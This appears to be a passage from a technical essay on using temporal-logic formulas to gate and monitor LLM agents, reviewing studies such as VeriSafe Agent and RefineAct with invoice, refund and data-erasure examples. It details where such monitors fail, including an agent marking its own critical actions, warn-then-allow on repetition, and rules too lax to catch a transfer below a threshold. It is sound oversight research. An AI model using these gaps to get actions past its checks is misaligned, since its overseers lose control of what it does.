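| All steps together | 54.4% | 60.1% | 46.2% |

Grounding is clearly the weakest step. The last row probably overstates how many formulas were correct, because it is higher than the row above it in two settings. The last row's figures nearly equal the share of formulas that gave the right verdict on both example traces, so some formulas with a wrong predicate evidently passed that test.

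The models were small, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, and current models should do better. They also had to recognise some odd phrases, such as "long chair" for a bench and "glass for alcoholic beverage" for a wine glass in the warehouse. All the sentences come from 43 templates, which may explain the perfect scores for translation. The invoice company can avoid much of the problem by having someone who knows the tools define refund(x) and approved(x) once, so that people writing rules choose from a list.

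In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the English policy for τ-bench's retail tasks into rules for Agent-C. With these rules, an agent using Qwen3-8B followed the policy in 100 percent of the ordinary tasks and completed 42.11 percent of them, the same results as with handwritten rules. The generated rules differed from the handwritten ones and tended to repeat checks that the rules for other tools already covered.

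This evidence is encouraging but limited. The experiment used one agent model and no adversarial tasks, so a rule that was too lenient towards a dishonest customer could have gone unnoticed. The handwritten rules printed in the paper are also an imperfect standard for comparison. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but the printed condition accepts any payment identifier containing "gift_card". It doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, though the refund tool might. Another printed rule is too strict because it accepts only email as identification, while the policy also allows name and postcode.

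### Rules made from a user's request

Handbook rules apply to every run, but a request such as "pay invoice 17 only if the discount still applies" adds its own condition. Two systems derive rules from such requests before the agent acts.

*Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriSafe Agent, which checks agents that operate phone apps. App developers declare the states that matter, such as the name of a restaurant or the time of a reservation, and GPT-4o translates the user's request into rules about those states. A program checks the rules' syntax and types, one model translates them back into English, and another compares the result with the request. A program then checks the agent's actions against the rules.

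Their main example is a request to reserve a table at restaurant R before 7 pm and to do nothing if the restaurant isn't available then. The printed rules require the reservation to be for today, which the request doesn't mention. They also let the agent finish as soon as it has found one unavailable time before 7 pm, so if 6:00 is taken, the agent may stop without a reservation even if 6:30 is free.

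The team used 300 instructions for 18 apps. For half of them, the recorded actions matched the instruction. For the other half, the team had changed a detail, for example from top-selling books to newly released ones, so the actions no longer matched. The table shows how often each checker was correct.

| Checker | 250 simpler instructions | 50 harder instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reviews each action beforehand | 80.4% | 68% |
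| GPT-4o reviews each action afterwards | 94.8% | 76% |
| VeriSafe Agent | 95.6% | 88% |
| VeriSafe Agent, given likely predicates | 99.2% | 94% |

Overall, VeriSafe Agent was right in 94.3 percent of cases, or 98.3 percent when it received a list of predicates that had worked before. The gain suggests that grounding caused many of the remaining errors, but the higher figure assumes that such a list exists for the request. Lee and colleagues also defined the app states by hand for the test because they had no access to the apps' source code. Both figures measure verdicts on the agent's actions, so a faulty rule counts as an error only if it changes the verdict.

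With feedback from the checks, the agent completed 19 of 25 hard tasks instead of 10, or 23 with the list of predicates. One design choice would be dangerous for payments. The agent itself marks which actions are critical, and only those get the strict check. For other actions, the system gives a warning, then allows the action if the agent repeats it.

*RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) goes further and derives a plan. A model first extracts the goal and its constraints from the request. A second model call breaks the goal into tool calls, each with a precondition and a postcondition, and lists risky text patterns such as `rm -rf`. A program then either approves each tool call, asks the user to confirm it, sends it back for revision or rejects it.

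In 144 simulated tasks, the share with a safety failure fell from 77 to 39 percent, and average helpfulness rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3. For financial tasks, the share fell only from 74 to 47 percent. The system sent back 27 percent of proposed actions, usually because the agent had skipped a step, and the agent corrected itself in 68 percent of those cases.

These results are hard to interpret because a language model scored the runs and the paper is inconsistent about which model ran the agent. Also, when an action needs the user's confirmation, the system itself seems to add the confirmation to the record, which may have made some runs look safer than they were.

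Batole and colleagues acknowledge that the program enforces the derived rules, not the user's actual goal, and they didn't measure how well the two match. Their own example has such a gap. The request is "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000." The printed plan first checks the balance, and the precondition for the transfer is that the balance is *known*, but nothing compares it with $1000. If the account held $600, the transfer would still go ahead if the user confirmed it.

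### Does each rule ever apply?

An agent that does nothing satisfies all three of the invoice company's rules, and a refusal to answer can count as grounded. A vacuity check looks for rules that hold only because nothing triggered them.

Suppose the company replaces its payment tool, but pay(x) still tests for the old tool's name. The approval rule is now true on every run, because pay(x) is never true. The company can notice this by counting how often each rule's condition was met: payments for the approval rule, new ledger entries for the record rule and claims for the sourcing rule. If the monitor counted no payments in a month when the bank statement shows 40, pay(x) is broken.

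A finer check is to replace part of a formula with "false" and evaluate the old runs again. If the company does this with approved(x) and no verdict changes, approvals made no difference in those runs. This check would have exposed the problem with the AgentDojo runs, where the approval rule had turned into a ban on risky actions.

### Can the agent obey all the rules at once?

A consistency check searches for a run that satisfies every rule. For the three rules, the check must also require the agent to do some work, or it will find a run in which the agent does nothing. The month's trace given at the beginning, without the payment of invoice 18, meets both requirements. In it, the agent pays an approved invoice, books it and reports it with a source.

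Now suppose the company adds a duty to erase personal data within 30 days of a request, and already has to keep ledger entries for seven years:

for all r: G (erasure(r) → F[0,30d] deleted(r))

for all r: G (deleted(r) → once[7y,∞) created(r))

In March the agent writes L3, which contains the name and bank account of a self-employed supplier. In June the supplier asks for erasure. The first rule requires deletion by July, and the second forbids it for almost seven more years.

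A simple consistency check misses this clash because both rules hold on any run where nobody asks for erasure. To find it, the check must test whether the agent can still comply whatever other people do. It searches for a compliant run after which one event outside the agent's control, here the erasure request, leaves the agent no way to continue without breaking a rule.

If the company misses the clash, the gate settles it by accident. It blocks the deletion, and a month later the monitor reports a breach of the erasure rule. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation makes an exception for data that a company has a legal obligation to keep. But adding "unless the company must keep r" to the condition of the first rule would cancel the duty for good, because the formula tests that condition only when the request arrives. The duty should begin once the retention period is over:

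due(r) = once erasure(r) ∧ once[7y,∞) created(r) ∧ ¬once deleted(r)

for all r: G (due(r) → F[0,30d] deleted(r))

The last part of due(r) keeps the rule from requiring a second deletion. The company may also be able to erase details it has no duty to keep, such as a phone number, immediately if it stores them separately from the entry. After L3 is deleted, an old report that cites it still satisfies the sourcing formula, because the formula tests the source when the agent makes the claim, but an auditor can no longer look the source up.

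Li, Tian and Zhong (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, automate a related check. Their program tests whether every run that satisfies a newly generated formula also satisfies the safety rules. If not, the program produces a counterexample, which a language model uses to correct the formula. They report that none of the final formulas violated the safety rules.

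A formula that no run can satisfy passes this test too, so the company would also need the consistency check. Li and colleagues also assume that the given safety rules are correct. The rule in their driving example appears to use → where the author meant "and after that". On an ordinary drive, where the car turns and goes straight at different moments, the rule is true only if the car has already arrived when the drive starts.

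### Would the test traces notice a wrong formula?

The company can keep a set of traces, each labeled with the verdict people agreed on, and check every new version of a rule against all of them. To test the set itself, someone can deliberately introduce a mistake into a formula. If no verdict changes, the traces can't reveal that mistake.

| Rule | Deliberate mistake | Trace that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
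| Approval | *once approved(x)* replaces the condition that each payment needs an unused approval | The manager approves invoice 17 once, and the agent pays it twice |
| Unaltered records | X ¬altered(r) replaces X G ¬altered(r) | The agent writes L1, reads it and then changes it |
| Sourced claims | The condition *once retrieved(s)* is missing | The report correctly cites a lease that the agent never opened |

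Each wrong formula is true on these traces, where the correct one is false. None of the three mistakes shows up on the month's trace with invoice 18 included, because the wrong and correct versions give the same results there. The approval rule fails at position 6, and the other two rules hold. A company that tested only on that trace could use all three faulty rules without noticing.

Some changes to a formula don't alter its meaning, such as replacing the forward form of the approval rule with its backward form. No trace satisfies one version and violates the other, and comparing their automata can confirm that they are equivalent. If the meaning does change, the comparison produces such a trace, which a person can judge and add to the stock.

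### Does a formula only move the error?

Using formulas may merely replace the agent's mistakes with the author's, and there is evidence for this. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), the first study of how people misunderstand LTL, tested researchers and learners in four rounds over two years and found several misconceptions. The gift-card condition, the missing 1,000-dollar threshold and the driving rule all come from papers by specialists. An agent might misjudge an occasional refund, but a wrong formula gives the wrong verdict on every refund of the same kind. Lee and colleagues note that a single wrong predicate could stop a task entirely, although they didn't see this happen.

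But anyone who reads the printed plan can see the missing threshold, and correcting it once fixes every later run that uses the rule. Nobody can tell from reading a prompt when a model will misapply it. Yang and colleagues' robot experiment offers some evidence that inspection helps. Agents broke the rules less often after experts had checked the formulas, though the checked formulas were also the standard for judging violations. VeriSafe Agent's results suggest that writing the rules once works better than judging each step afresh. It used the same model as the two reviewers, and its lead over them was larger on the harder instructions, which involve more steps.

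This reply is strongest for rules that a company uses for months. VeriSafe Agent and RefineAct write new rules for each request, so nobody tests those rules on a set of traces before the agent acts. For a request that involves money, the system could show the user a trace that is allowed under only one of the two most likely readings, such as a transfer to Alice with 600 dollars in the account, and ask whether to allow it. None of these studies tested whether people choose better formulas this way, or how many mistakes in a company's rules such tests would catch.
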